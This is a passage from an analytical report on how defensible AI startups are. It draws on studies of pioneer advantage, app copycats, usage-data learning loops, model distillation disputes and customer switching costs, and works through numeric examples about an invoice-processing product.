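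Kim and colleagues also measured how distinctive the new products were by counting how many others launched on the same day with the same combination of category tags. After ChatGPT's release, solo products became more distinctive relative to those of teams, with roughly 4% fewer same-day products carrying identical tags (0.036 on a logarithmic scale). Kim and colleagues conclude that these gains fade over time, perhaps because founders who use similar tools drift toward similar products.

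Kim and colleagues' yearly estimates don't show that fading. Compared with 2022, the solo advantage was 0.028 in 2023 and 0.037 in both 2024 and 2025. Distinctiveness may have fallen for solo makers and teams together, which a comparison between the two would miss. They also measured each product only at launch, so they can't tell whether an individual venture becomes less distinctive as it ages. For an assessor, the finding suggests that an unusual product at launch is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

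### How often pioneers kept their lead

If time always built protection, the first company in a market should usually keep its lead. Golder and Tellis (1993) checked this against history in *Pioneer Advantage*. Earlier studies had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets, but those studies left out failed companies and often relied on managers to say whether their own business was a pioneer. In one large database, 52% of businesses had called themselves pioneers.

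Golder and Tellis instead read articles and books, many written when each market was new, to identify the pioneer, the first company to sell in each category. Their main figures cover 36 categories, from chewing gum to personal computers. They counted a pioneer as failed if sales under its original brand name had ended. They also tracked the "early leader", the company with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly. Early leaders entered 13 years after pioneers on average, and five years after in categories that began after the Second World War.

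| Outcome by about 1990 | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

In the postwar categories, the median pioneer led for only five years. Pioneers also failed more often in durable goods (67%) than in nondurable goods (28%), a difference Golder and Tellis attribute to faster technological change. AI software also changes quickly, so its pioneers may fail at a rate closer to 67%.

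The comparison is partly unfair to pioneers. Golder and Tellis chose pioneers by entry date but early leaders by success, so the early leaders had already succeeded when the comparison began. A startup with product-market fit has also proved something, so its prospects are probably better than the pioneers' 47% failure rate suggests. But Golder and Tellis credit early leaders with spotting the opportunity and committing large resources to it, which describes a better-equipped rival. IBM, the leader in personal computers at the time of the study, entered in 1981, six years after the pioneer, MITS.

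The results also depend on how broadly one defines a market. Golder and Tellis count 3M's Thermofax as the first copying machine and Xerox as a follower, but if plain-paper copiers are a separate market, Xerox is the pioneer. Golder and Tellis chose broad categories because every market leader counts as a pioneer if the categories are narrow enough. They also measured success by market share, so a pioneer that made good money for five years and then closed counts as a failure.

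### Which copies take customers

Mobile apps are closer to AI software, since developers can copy them cheaply and users can switch between them in a minute. Wang, Li and Singh (2018), in *Copycats vs. Original Mobile Apps*, studied 10,100 action games that 5,141 developers released in Apple's App Store over five years. They identified copies with software that compares text and images, separated the deceptive copies from the rest, and estimated how each kind affected demand for the original.

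Wang and colleagues found that high-quality copies that did not deceive users reduced demand for the original. Low-quality, deceptive copies increased it, perhaps because they worked as free advertising. Across all copies, they found no statistically significant effect.

That average combines effects in opposite directions, so it should not reassure a startup facing a strong rival. Cloudflare's copy of Jev was an openly competing product from a capable company, the kind of copy that took demand from game developers. The average is more relevant to the weak imitations that follow a successful launch. A good copy of a business product may win customers more slowly than a copied game, because business software may have to be connected to other systems, such as accounting.

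People kept making original apps despite cheap copying. According to INFORMS's *Imitation is the most sincere form of flattery*, a summary by the study's publisher, the share of originals among monthly releases fell from 90% to 45% between 2012 and 2017, while total releases grew from 50 a month to more than 400. Originals therefore rose from about 45 a month to at least 180, and copies from about 5 to at least 220. The figures do not show how many of those originals made money.

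### What testing in public reveals

Startups learn by trying things on customers, often in public. The popular "lean startup" method encourages founders to release early versions and learn from the response, which lets rivals watch the experiments. Contigiani (2023), in *Experimentation and appropriability in early-stage ventures*, investigated whether founders take this risk into account. He measured how much 1,203 US software ventures experimented by looking at the labels they gave their releases, such as "beta" for a test version. He then compared the periods before and after the 2014 *Alice* ruling against many software patents.

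Ventures that lost patent protection, mainly those building financial software, became less likely than other ventures to experiment in the market. The effect was stronger both where competition was strong and where ventures faced little uncertainty and so had less to learn. The working-paper version, *Experimentation and Appropriability in Early-Stage Ventures*, also reports that affected ventures entered the market earlier.

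Contigiani measured how founders behaved, so the study shows that they feared imitation but not how often it happened. Coding agents give founders more reason to fear imitation, but a startup that stops experimenting to avoid being copied gives up the knowledge that a rival would find hardest to rebuild. Testing with a few customers under a confidentiality agreement protects some of the secret but produces fewer and less varied reactions.

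### When defensibility arises

Investors disagree about whether a young company should already be defensible. Gil thinks most software companies don't start out that way. A team of two to five people typically builds the first product in 6 to 12 months, and others can easily copy it. Exceptions include companies that need a license or a bank's cooperation, and those whose product takes rare expertise to build. The rest become more defensible over several years through integrations, long contracts, a broad range of products or a brand. Gil concludes that serving a customer's need well often matters more at first than defensibility.

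SignalFire's *Moats are for castles* (2026) goes further and calls early moats in AI mostly theoretical. The firm argues that a feature that exists only because current models do something badly will disappear with the next release, and that companies become defensible by surviving several waves of better models. It suggests asking whether a dramatic improvement in the models would make the product more or less valuable. Bryan Kim's *In Consumer AI, Momentum Is the Moat* (2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, says that consumer AI currently has no moats and that the companies that launch, improve and gain attention fastest will win. Both firms have a reason to favor this view, because they invest in startups that may not have any other advantage yet.

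Speed can protect a startup less once rivals have the same tools, and Bryan Kim describes startups building similar products, sometimes on the same models. Suppose a startup adds one feature a week and a rival takes 12 weeks to copy each one. The startup stays 12 features ahead. If coding agents double the speed of both, the lead is still 12 features, but the rival can close it in 6 weeks if the startup stops adding features. If agents double only the speed of copying, which is easier to specify than invention, the lead shrinks to 6 features.

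Gil partly anticipates the reply. He says speed works better against incumbents than against other startups, which may be able to match it, but adds that few teams keep up a high pace for long. The Product Hunt results also suggest that access to similar models does not guarantee that everyone will use them equally well, because teams gained ground in the top ten while everyone had such access. But a lead based on better execution can vanish when a few key people leave.

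In the bathtub comparison, speed is the rate at which water flows in, while trust, a reliability record and knowledge of customers are the water already in the tub. A rival can match a startup's speed as soon as it hires or buys enough capacity, so moving fast protects the startup to the extent that it builds up these assets before the rival arrives. An assessor should ask how much of them the startup gained over the last year.

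That makes the length of the quiet period crucial. Gil says that a successful startup competes mainly with other startups for its first four or five years, and that large companies usually turn their attention to it after four to seven. He also notes that Microsoft and other incumbents moved much sooner in generative AI. Cloudflare answered Jev in 16 days. Planning to earn defensibility later was safer when a startup had about five years to do it.

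In the invoice example, suppose customers also insist on a year of service without a serious failure. A new startup that needs 23 weeks to build the product and pass the audit would then need 75 weeks to compete fully. Doubling its engineering speed would only cut that to about 70. The incumbent would still need only 14 weeks if its customers accept the reliability record of its existing accounting software as evidence. In that case, the original startup's year of good service gives it little lead over the incumbent, though it still has a long lead over the newcomer.

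## Testing whether usage data gives a lasting lead

Usage data, like trust, accumulates over time. Its advocates also claim that the companies with the most data gain new data and new customers fastest. If they are right, the tap in the bathtub comparison opens wider as the water rises, and a rival that starts late will keep falling further behind, however well it rebuilds the product.

In *Usage as the Moat in AI* (2023), the investor Tomasz Tunguz predicted that usage would be "the enduring moat". He argued that a company learns from more queries where its system fails and improves the product, which attracts more users, who send more queries. The economists Hagiu and Wright, in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, consider this assumption wrong more often than not, because "people grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers".

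### What each link of the loop needs

More users produce useful data only if the product records whether its output was right and the company has permission to use those records. An employee who corrects an amount that the invoice product misread shows the company the error, but if the employee overlooks the mistake and approves the invoice, the record looks like a success.

More data improves the product only if the records contain something a rival can't learn elsewhere and the company hasn't already learned most of it. For example, a company learns very little from the thousandth invoice from the same supplier.

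A better product attracts more users only if buyers can notice the improvement and care about it. Even then, the startup has to turn usage data into a better product and more users faster than its rival does. An incumbent with ten times as many customers can collect in ten weeks as much usage data as the startup collected in almost two years.

### Learning across customers and within one account

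*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Learning across users pools everyone's data, as when Google Maps predicts traffic better for each driver because other drivers use it. Learning within one user's account improves the product only for that user, as when Google's Nest thermostat learns a household's preferred temperatures. The invoice product does both. Every customer benefits when it learns to read an unfamiliar tax form, but only one benefits when it learns that this customer books courier charges to a particular account.

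In the model, which their 2020 working paper sets out in detail, two companies compete over an unlimited number of periods. Both set prices in each period, and customers take the better deal. A product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any learning, N is the amount of past business the company has learned from, and f(N) is the value that learning adds, up to a limit. Once both companies have learned all they can, the one with the larger total wins, even if it started later. Before then, a company that is behind can still win by charging less while it learns.

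Suppose the startup's invoice product is worth $110 a month to a customer, including $10 from what it has learned from usage data, and has nothing left to learn. A rival with a better model offers a product worth $105 a month for the first 12 months and $115 after that, once it has learned from its users. Both products cost the same to run. If the startup cuts its price to cost, the rival has to charge $5 a month less than cost for the first year, losing $60 per customer. In the second year it can charge $5 a month more than cost and recover the $60, ignoring interest. The rival therefore has to spend $60 per customer to overcome the data lead, which a well-funded company can afford. If the rival's product could never be worth more than $108 a month, it would never recover that money, and the startup's lead would last.

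Pooled learning gives new customers a better product from the first day, so it helps the startup win customers as well as keep them. Learning within an account doesn't help a new customer at first, so a rival can compete for that customer on equal terms. But it gives existing customers more to lose by leaving the longer they stay.

Hagiu and Wright find that the conditions for winning are the same under pooled and account-level learning, but the winner earns more from pooled learning. With account-level learning, customers can foresee that they will depend on the company they choose and would be better off if the other company remained a serious alternative for them, so the winner has to offer them a better price. Real finance departments may not look that far ahead, in which case account-level learning would be worth more to the vendor than the model implies.

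A competition regulator that forces the leader to share its data could help or hurt customers. In the model, customers generally benefit when the weaker company learns more. But if companies expect to have to share their data, they have less reason to charge low prices early to win it, and customers may end up worse off.

### How much more data is worth

The value of a data lead depends on the shape of the learning curve. A common way to describe it is

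error = floor + b × n^(−β)

where n is the number of records and the floor is the error rate that no amount of this data will remove. The other two numbers describe the reducible error: b sets its size, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as data accumulates. With β = 0.3, ten times the data multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5.

Suppose the floor for reading invoices is 5% and the leader's reducible error is 1%, so it gets 6% of invoices wrong. A rival with a tenth of the data has twice the reducible error and gets 7% wrong. The table also shows what happens when a better base model, the general model both products run on, lowers the floor to 2%.

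| Data, as a share of the leader's | Error with the old base model | Error with the new base model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 3% |
| 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 1% | 9% | 6% |

With the new model, the leader's error rate is one percentage point lower than that of a rival with a tenth of the data. A customer with 1,000 invoices a month would find 30 errors using the leader's product and 40 using the rival's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the customer would need to run about 5,300 invoices through each product, which is more than five months' volume. If each error takes 15 minutes to fix, the rival's product adds two and a half hours of work a month, and a modest discount would make up for that. If the product read drug orders in a hospital, the same gap could decide the purchase.

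The table also shows that a company can lose its lead by upgrading late. A rival with 1% of the data and the new model makes as few errors as a leader that still uses the old one.

The curve casts doubt on the loop itself. If the leader wins 50% more customers and its data grows in proportion, its error rate falls from 6% to about 5.9%. For the loop to continue, an improvement of about a tenth of a percentage point would have to attract the next wave of customers.

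### What measurements show

These curves are illustrations, and evidence from real products is scarcer. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's sales data to test how forecasts improve with more data. Statistical theory suggests that errors should shrink in line with 1/√N + 1/√T, where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods a product has been on sale. In practice, longer sales histories improved the forecasts, but adding products made almost no difference.

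If invoice data followed the same pattern, the startup would learn more from a second year of one customer's records than from signing up many new customers. But retail forecasting is a different task, and Amazon may already have had so many products that a few more could not help. A small startup could gain more from each new customer than Amazon did from each new product.

Web search is a more favorable case for the loop, because people type many rare queries and their clicks show which results they wanted. Hagiu and Wright cite a 2018 study by Schaefer and colleagues, which found that a search engine returns better results when it has more records of past searches, and that data about the individual user helps especially. The study supports the link from data to quality, but it does not show how much of a search engine's market share comes from quality and how much from the distribution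 advantage of being the default on people's devices.

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, uses usage data to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain), which the company published in September 2025, describes the process in detail. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key or ignores it, so every suggestion Tab shows produces a training signal at no extra cost.

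Cursor uses reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce outputs that get a high score. In a simplified version of its scoring, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the probability that the programmer accepts a suggestion is p, showing it scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, on average. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

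The training method requires user reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects reactions before each training step. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the gain came from interrupting them less often.

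This is good evidence that usage data can improve an AI product quickly, but weaker evidence that it gives a lasting lead. Jackson and colleagues compare the new model with the old one and don't report how well a model trained on a tenth of the traffic would do. The method relies on fresh reactions, so old logs contribute little. Cursor's advantage therefore comes more from its current traffic than from its archive, and a rival with enough traffic can use the same method. GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, also uses reinforcement learning to train its edit-suggestion model and updates it continuously.

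### How a company loses a data lead

A general model can overtake a specialist one. In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial text from Bloomberg's archives and a similar amount of general text. Within months, researchers reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, did better on most of the financial tests they compared.

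Bloomberg's archive consisted of documents, not usage data, but a startup that trains a model on its users' corrections runs the same risk. Bloomberg kept the archive and can supply those documents to any newer model. Data that a product looks up keeps its value when the base model changes, as KPMG's archive probably would. A company that trains a model on its data has to repeat the training with each new model, and may find that the new one already has most of the information the data provided.

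Customers can also interrupt the loop by restricting how the supplier uses their data. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that banks, healthcare providers, law firms and public bodies require documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable. Business contracts often also forbid the supplier to train shared models on the customer's records. If such contracts covered 80% of the leader's invoices, its error rate with the old base model would be 6.6% instead of 6%. A rival with a tenth of the leader's volume, and permission to train on all of it, would still have a 7% error rate, so the gap would shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.4. Contracts are more likely to allow learning within the customer's own account, because the records stay there.

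A rival may even benefit from the data without having it. Using distillation, it could send thousands of invoices to the startup's product and train its own model on the answers, including the wrong ones. This would capture some of what the product had learned from all its customers, because every account benefits from that learning, but not what it had learned inside another customer's account.

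### The 2026 distillation dispute

The largest dispute over distillation involves model labs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In September, according to CyberScoop, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory that called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

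China's government had already rejected such charges. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, US officials threatened sanctions, and the Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them.

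Distillation is not illegal in itself, and labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

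People who accept that Chinese developers distilled American models still disagree about how much it helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) considers the effect oversold and doubts that Chinese labs would slow down much without distillation.

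The researcher Nathan Lambert analyzes Anthropic's figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but estimates that those of MiniMax and Moonshot could amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a dataset used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3. That is enough to improve a model meaningfully, although some teacher models' outputs unexpectedly make the student model worse. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert adds that distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new domain and needs examples to start from. The developer then has to train the model at length on its own attempts.

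An application company is in a weaker position than Anthropic because it probably can't detect distillation as well as a large lab can. But its rivals in invoice processing may also gain less from distillation, since they can already buy access to strong general models.

### How much a copy learns from watching

Two experiments from late 2026 measured how much a weaker model can gain from a stronger one's visible behavior. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) recorded the actions of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that hides its full reasoning, and the short reasoning summaries OpenAI provides. They then trained two much smaller open models on these records. AppWorld tests whether a model can carry out tasks in everyday apps, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix real software problems.

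| Test | Student's size, in parameters | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 4 billion | 7% | 48% | 89% | 50% |
| AppWorld | 32 billion | 12% | 59% | 89% | 61% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 billion | 3% | 28% | 88% | 29% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 32 billion | 6% | 35% | 88% | 36% |

The AppWorld gains came from only 270 recorded runs, which a rival could collect cheaply. But even after training, the students still performed far worse than the teacher. The teacher completed every task in 82% of AppWorld's scenarios, which are groups of tasks, while the smaller student did so in 31%, so consistency was harder to copy than occasional success.

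Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026), in *D-Skill*, improved the student without retraining it. They had both models attempt the same tasks, asked another model to compare the attempts, and compiled the lessons into a written guide for the student to consult. The guide closed 75% to 95% of the gap on tests involving spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles.

The spreadsheet and household results are less surprising than they look, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately created the gap in those tests by giving the teacher a written guide, and another written guide was well suited to closing it. The chess teachers had no such guide, but the method closed 75% and 88% of the gap for the two pairs of models. A startup whose lead consists mostly of well-written instructions to a general model has reason to worry, because a rival may be able to infer equivalent instructions by watching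 the product work.

Taboga sets out an argument that imitation should transfer poorly to long tasks. A student learns what to do in the situations the teacher encounters. After a mistake, it may face a situation the teacher never got into, with no example of how to recover. If the student departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 1%, the chance is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100.

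These figures overstate the failure rate, because not every departure ruins a task and a student that was already competent may recover by itself. The students' remaining shortfall in the *CoT-Proxy* experiment fits the argument, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. The teacher averaged about 17 steps in both tests, yet much less of its ability transferred on SWE-bench Verified. Taboga concludes that whether a data lead lasts is an open empirical question.

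### Checks an assessor can run

An investor with access to the company can ask it to test the product without its proprietary data. The engineers give careful, ordinary instructions to the newest general model, since a rival would use that, and run the same few thousand difficult invoices through this version and the full product. If removing the data raises the error rate only from 6% to 6.2%, a rival doesn't need the data either.

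The company can also estimate its own learning curve by training on 1%, 10% and 100% of its records. Suppose the error rates are 9%, 7% and 6%. The first tenfold increase in data removed two percentage points of error and the second removed one. If the gains keep halving, the next increase would remove half a point, and the error rate would eventually level off at 5%. The test batch has to be large, because random variation in a few hundred invoices could hide differences of this size.

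To separate the two kinds of learning, the assessor can compare error rates in week-old and year-old accounts, using customers with similar invoices. A large difference suggests account-level learning, which helps keep existing customers but does little to win new ones. To see how quickly the data goes stale, the engineers can train on only the last six months of data. If the product is just as good, a rival with similar traffic needs only six months of data, however long the startup has been collecting it.

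The contracts show how much of the data the startup may use. The assessor should ask what share of last year's records came from customers who permit training, and whether that permission continues after a customer leaves or the company is sold. The assessor should also ask how many invoices one account can submit before anybody investigates, since that limits how quickly a rival can collect answers for distillation.

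An outsider without access to the company's systems, such as a competition official, can open a trial account and compare the product with a current general model on the same files. The difference is easier to judge in money. If the general model makes ten more errors per 1,000 invoices and each costs $10 to fix, the startup's data saves a customer with 1,000 invoices a month $100 a month. A rival that uses the general model and charges $150 a month less would still be cheaper overall.

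## Measuring how hard it is for customers to leave

A rival whose product would leave a customer $50 a month better off may still fail to win that customer. Switching takes money and time and carries some risk, while the gain over three years is only $1,800. If switching costs more than $1,800 in total, the customer is better off staying with the startup.

### What a switching cost consists of

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the economics of switching costs. A customer faces a switching cost when changing sellers would mean repeating an investment specific to its current seller. The investment may be equipment, a working relationship or the time spent learning to use a product. Some switching costs are psychological, and others come from contracts, such as a loyalty discount that the customer loses by leaving.

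A customer has reason to move when

monthly gain × months of expected use > switching cost

The table applies this to the invoice product, with invented figures and staff time valued at $50 an hour. In the last column, an AI agent does most of the work of moving the data.

| Cost of moving | Basis | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining staff | 16 hours | $800 | $800 |
| Moving supplier records and approval rules | 20 hours, or 4 with an agent | $1,000 | $200 |
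| Ending the contract | Already expired | $0 | $0 |
| Risk | 5% chance of a $10,000 disruption | $500 | $500 |
| Total | | $2,300 | $1,500 |

The customer expects to gain $1,800 from switching, so it stays if it has to move the data by hand and leaves if an agent can do it. If the contract had six months left at $200 a month, the customer would owe another $1,200 and would stay either way.

A rival can also cover the customer's switching cost. In the first case, a credit of a little over $500 would be enough to change the customer's decision, or about $500,000 for 1,000 customers. A model lab or a large incumbent could easily afford that. Risk is harder to offset with a credit, because the money does little to help a finance director who has to explain a failed year-end close.

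Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. A customer that has learned to use two products can switch between them without learning either again, but it incurs a transactional cost, such as returning rented equipment, every time it switches. A finance department that has tested a rival's product for a month has therefore already done some of the learning that leaving would require.

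### What lock-in is worth to the seller

Customers who can't easily leave will pay more, but the seller may have spent the extra money on winning them. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two equal sellers compete for one customer over two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs $1,000 a year and switching sellers costs the customer $300. In the second year the rival can't profitably charge less than $1,000, so the current seller can charge just under $1,300. Both sellers know this in advance, so they cut their first-year price to about $700 to win the customer. The customer pays about $2,000 over the two years, which is what it costs to serve them, so the seller makes no profit from the lock-in.

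Competition is rarely that complete. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that sellers often keep part of the gain, and that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than to lower them. A startup that signed its customers before any rival existed had less need to offer them discounts, so it may keep most of the gain. An investor should still compare the extra margin on old customers with what the startup spent on discounts, free trials and sales staff to get them.

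### Why it doesn't win new customers

Switching costs don't affect businesses that have never used an invoice product. Suppose the startup serves all 1,000 businesses that use such a product, and two years later 5,000 businesses use one. The startup has kept 900 of its customers and won a quarter of the 4,000 newcomers. It now has 1,900 customers, nearly twice as many as before, but the rival has the other 3,100.

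Locked-in customers can make it harder for a startup to compete for new ones. Suppose the startup earns a margin of $40 a month on each of its 900 old customers, and a rival charges $25 less. Matching that price for everyone would cost the startup $22,500 a month on its old customers and leave a margin of $15 on each new one, so it would need 1,500 extra new customers to break even. The rival has no old customers whose margins it would have to cut. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat-cat effect", and it makes entry easier for a company that targets only new customers. The startup can avoid it by offering the discount only to new customers, if its old customers don't find out and ask for the same.

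A rival has a much harder time entering a market if it needs the startup's existing customers to reach a viable size. This was an obstacle when building the product took a large team. A rival that uses coding agents to build a copy cheaply can break even with fewer customers, and in a growing market it can find them among customers new to the market.

### How quickly buyers change AI models

Markets for AI models show what customers do when switching takes almost no technical work. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from nearly every lab. Developers there switch models by changing one string of text in a program, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

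Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025. New models gained users fast and leveled off within a few weeks, but their usage came from different sources. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival models showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without an obvious drop in any comparable model, which suggests it brought in new usage. Fradkin cautions that another event in those weeks, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, could produce similar patterns.

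*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the OpenRouter data to December 2025. The ten most used models that month accounted for around 60% of usage. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* also uses OpenRouter data and again reports frequent turnover among the leaders.

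Turnover in market share exaggerates how many customers leave. Some of the turnover happens within one lab, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced 3.5. Market growth accounts for more. In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) counted 3.23 trillion tokens a week on the models he studied in late August 2025 and 9.89 trillion in late February 2026. A model that processed a steady 1 trillion a week would have fallen from a 31% share to 10%, even if it kept every customer.

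### How many products customers use at once

Fradkin also found that users of two coding apps and two chat apps, all popular, relied on a mix of models. Demirer and colleagues seem to contradict him. Using firm-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025, they found that most firms stayed with one model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to April 2026, reports much the same for applications.

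In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users in late 2025 which chat assistants they had used in the previous six months.

| Who was counted | Period counted | Used two or more | Concentration on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms on Azure (Demirer and colleagues) | One month, mid-2025 | Just under 50% | Most of these firms gave one model over 90% of their use |
| Applications on OpenRouter (*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*) | Latest month of data | 35.8% | The median application gave one model 100% |
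| 170 chat users (Awan and colleagues) | Six months, late 2025 | 82.4% | Not reported |

Most of the conflict comes from differences in whom the researchers counted and for how long. Fradkin combined all the users of each app, so if half choose Claude and half choose Gemini, the app shows a mix even though nobody uses both. The survey covers six months, so it includes assistants that people tried once and dropped. The Azure figures probably understate how many firms use several models. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure in those years came from OpenAI, so a firm that bought Claude elsewhere could still count as using a single model.

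The survey sample is also small and unusual. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through Reddit communities interested in technology, and about 80% of respondents used AI chat daily or almost daily. They conclude that switching costs are negligible, which fits their finding that 52.9% of respondents used three or more assistants. But keeping a free account with a second assistant is easier than giving up the first. They have little evidence on people who changed their main assistant. Only 14 respondents had switched to Claude, 11 of them from ChatGPT.

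Demirer and colleagues interpret firms' use of second models as mostly experimentation. On that reading, a customer who tries a rival's product is not necessarily starting to leave a startup. Concentration on one model doesn't prove lock-in either. A firm that gives all its work to one model but switches to a new one every six months would look loyal in data from any single month. Distinguishing it from a firm that stays with the same model requires records that follow each firm over time.

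### Why some buyers stay

Many buyers stay with an expensive model when a cheaper one is as good, which is surprising if switching is easy. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can offer, with open models, which any company can download and run. On OpenRouter, closed models received 80% of tokens on average, although they cost about six times as much as open models and scored only about 10% higher on benchmarks. Open models usually caught up within three to six months.

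Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 if they had replaced closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. The figure is uncertain because it extrapolates from a platform with just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue also could not determine whether switching costs, brand, lack of information or something else kept buyers from switching. Some of that money may have paid for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. Fradkin raises the same possibility about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million input tokens when Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored higher on a coding benchmark.

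Lisk's results also suggest a divide between open and closed products. He estimates that when a product's price changed, customers moved to others in the same group about 15 times as readily as to those in the other group. A 10% price rise reduced a product's use by only about 8%. Each product in his study combined several models from one company, so the figures don't describe any single model.

The cost of testing may explain part of this. Suppose a new model costs one-sixth as much as the current one, but checking that it works properly takes two weeks of an engineer's time, or $8,000. A company that spends $500 a month would save about $417 and need 19 months to recover the cost, by which time both models would be out of date. A company that spends $50,000 a month would recover it in about six days. A modest switching cost can therefore keep small customers while the largest ones leave,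 and a startup that counts customers instead of revenue may notice the loss too late.

OpenRouter's data suggest that when users first adopt a model also affects whether they stay. *State of AI* (2026), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens on the platform, grouped users by the month in which they first used a model. Most groups shrank quickly, but about 40% of the first users of Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) were still active in the fifth month. The study attributes this to these models being the first to do a particular job well enough, after which users built their systems around them.

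That is encouraging for a startup that reaches customers first, but there are other possible explanations. People who adopt a model in its first month may have used the same lab's previous model and already know that it suits their work. The study also counts users as gone if they leave OpenRouter to buy the same model directly from the lab. Even in the best groups, only 40% of users remained after five months.

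Gemini 2.0 Flash shows why adoption and retention need separate measurements. Fradkin found that it grew faster than any comparable model in early 2025. *State of AI* found that its users then left at a similarly high rate whichever month they had started, and Demirer and colleagues report that its share was negligible by December.

### Products that hold the customer's records

An AI model stores little of a customer's data, whereas business software often holds years of records. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study of 1970s mainframe computers by Greenstein, who found that US federal agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after he controlled for other influences on the choice.

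In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) propose that records that help customers defend a result later matter especially for AI products. They distinguish the value of being able to defend a result from the value of the finished task. An invoice product delivers the value of a finished task when it reads an amount correctly. It delivers the other kind when it can show an auditor, two years later, who approved the payment, on what evidence, and under which rule. They call the resources that make this possible "accountability assets", which include evidence trails, review steps, sign-offs and records of who was responsible.

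They argue that these assets keep work inside a product when checking the result takes a lot of work or when responsibility for it is hard to pass to someone else. Signing off a company's accounts meets both conditions, while reading a total off an invoice meets neither, since anyone can compare the number with the document. One product may do both kinds of work, so an assessor should judge each function separately. For example, a general AI model might take over the invoice reading while the startup keeps the approvals.

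The argument is theoretical, and Hydari and Muzaffar present no data on whether customers with such records stay longer. The records may not hold a customer for long. A customer could keep the old product as a read-only archive and start using the new one on the first day of a financial year. Its auditor would then have to look in two places, which is inconvenient but wouldn't prevent the switch. The records the auditor relies on may also be outside the startup's product. If they are in the accounting system, where the approved invoices end up, the incumbent that sells that system has the stronger hold on the customer.

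### How AI changes the cost of leaving

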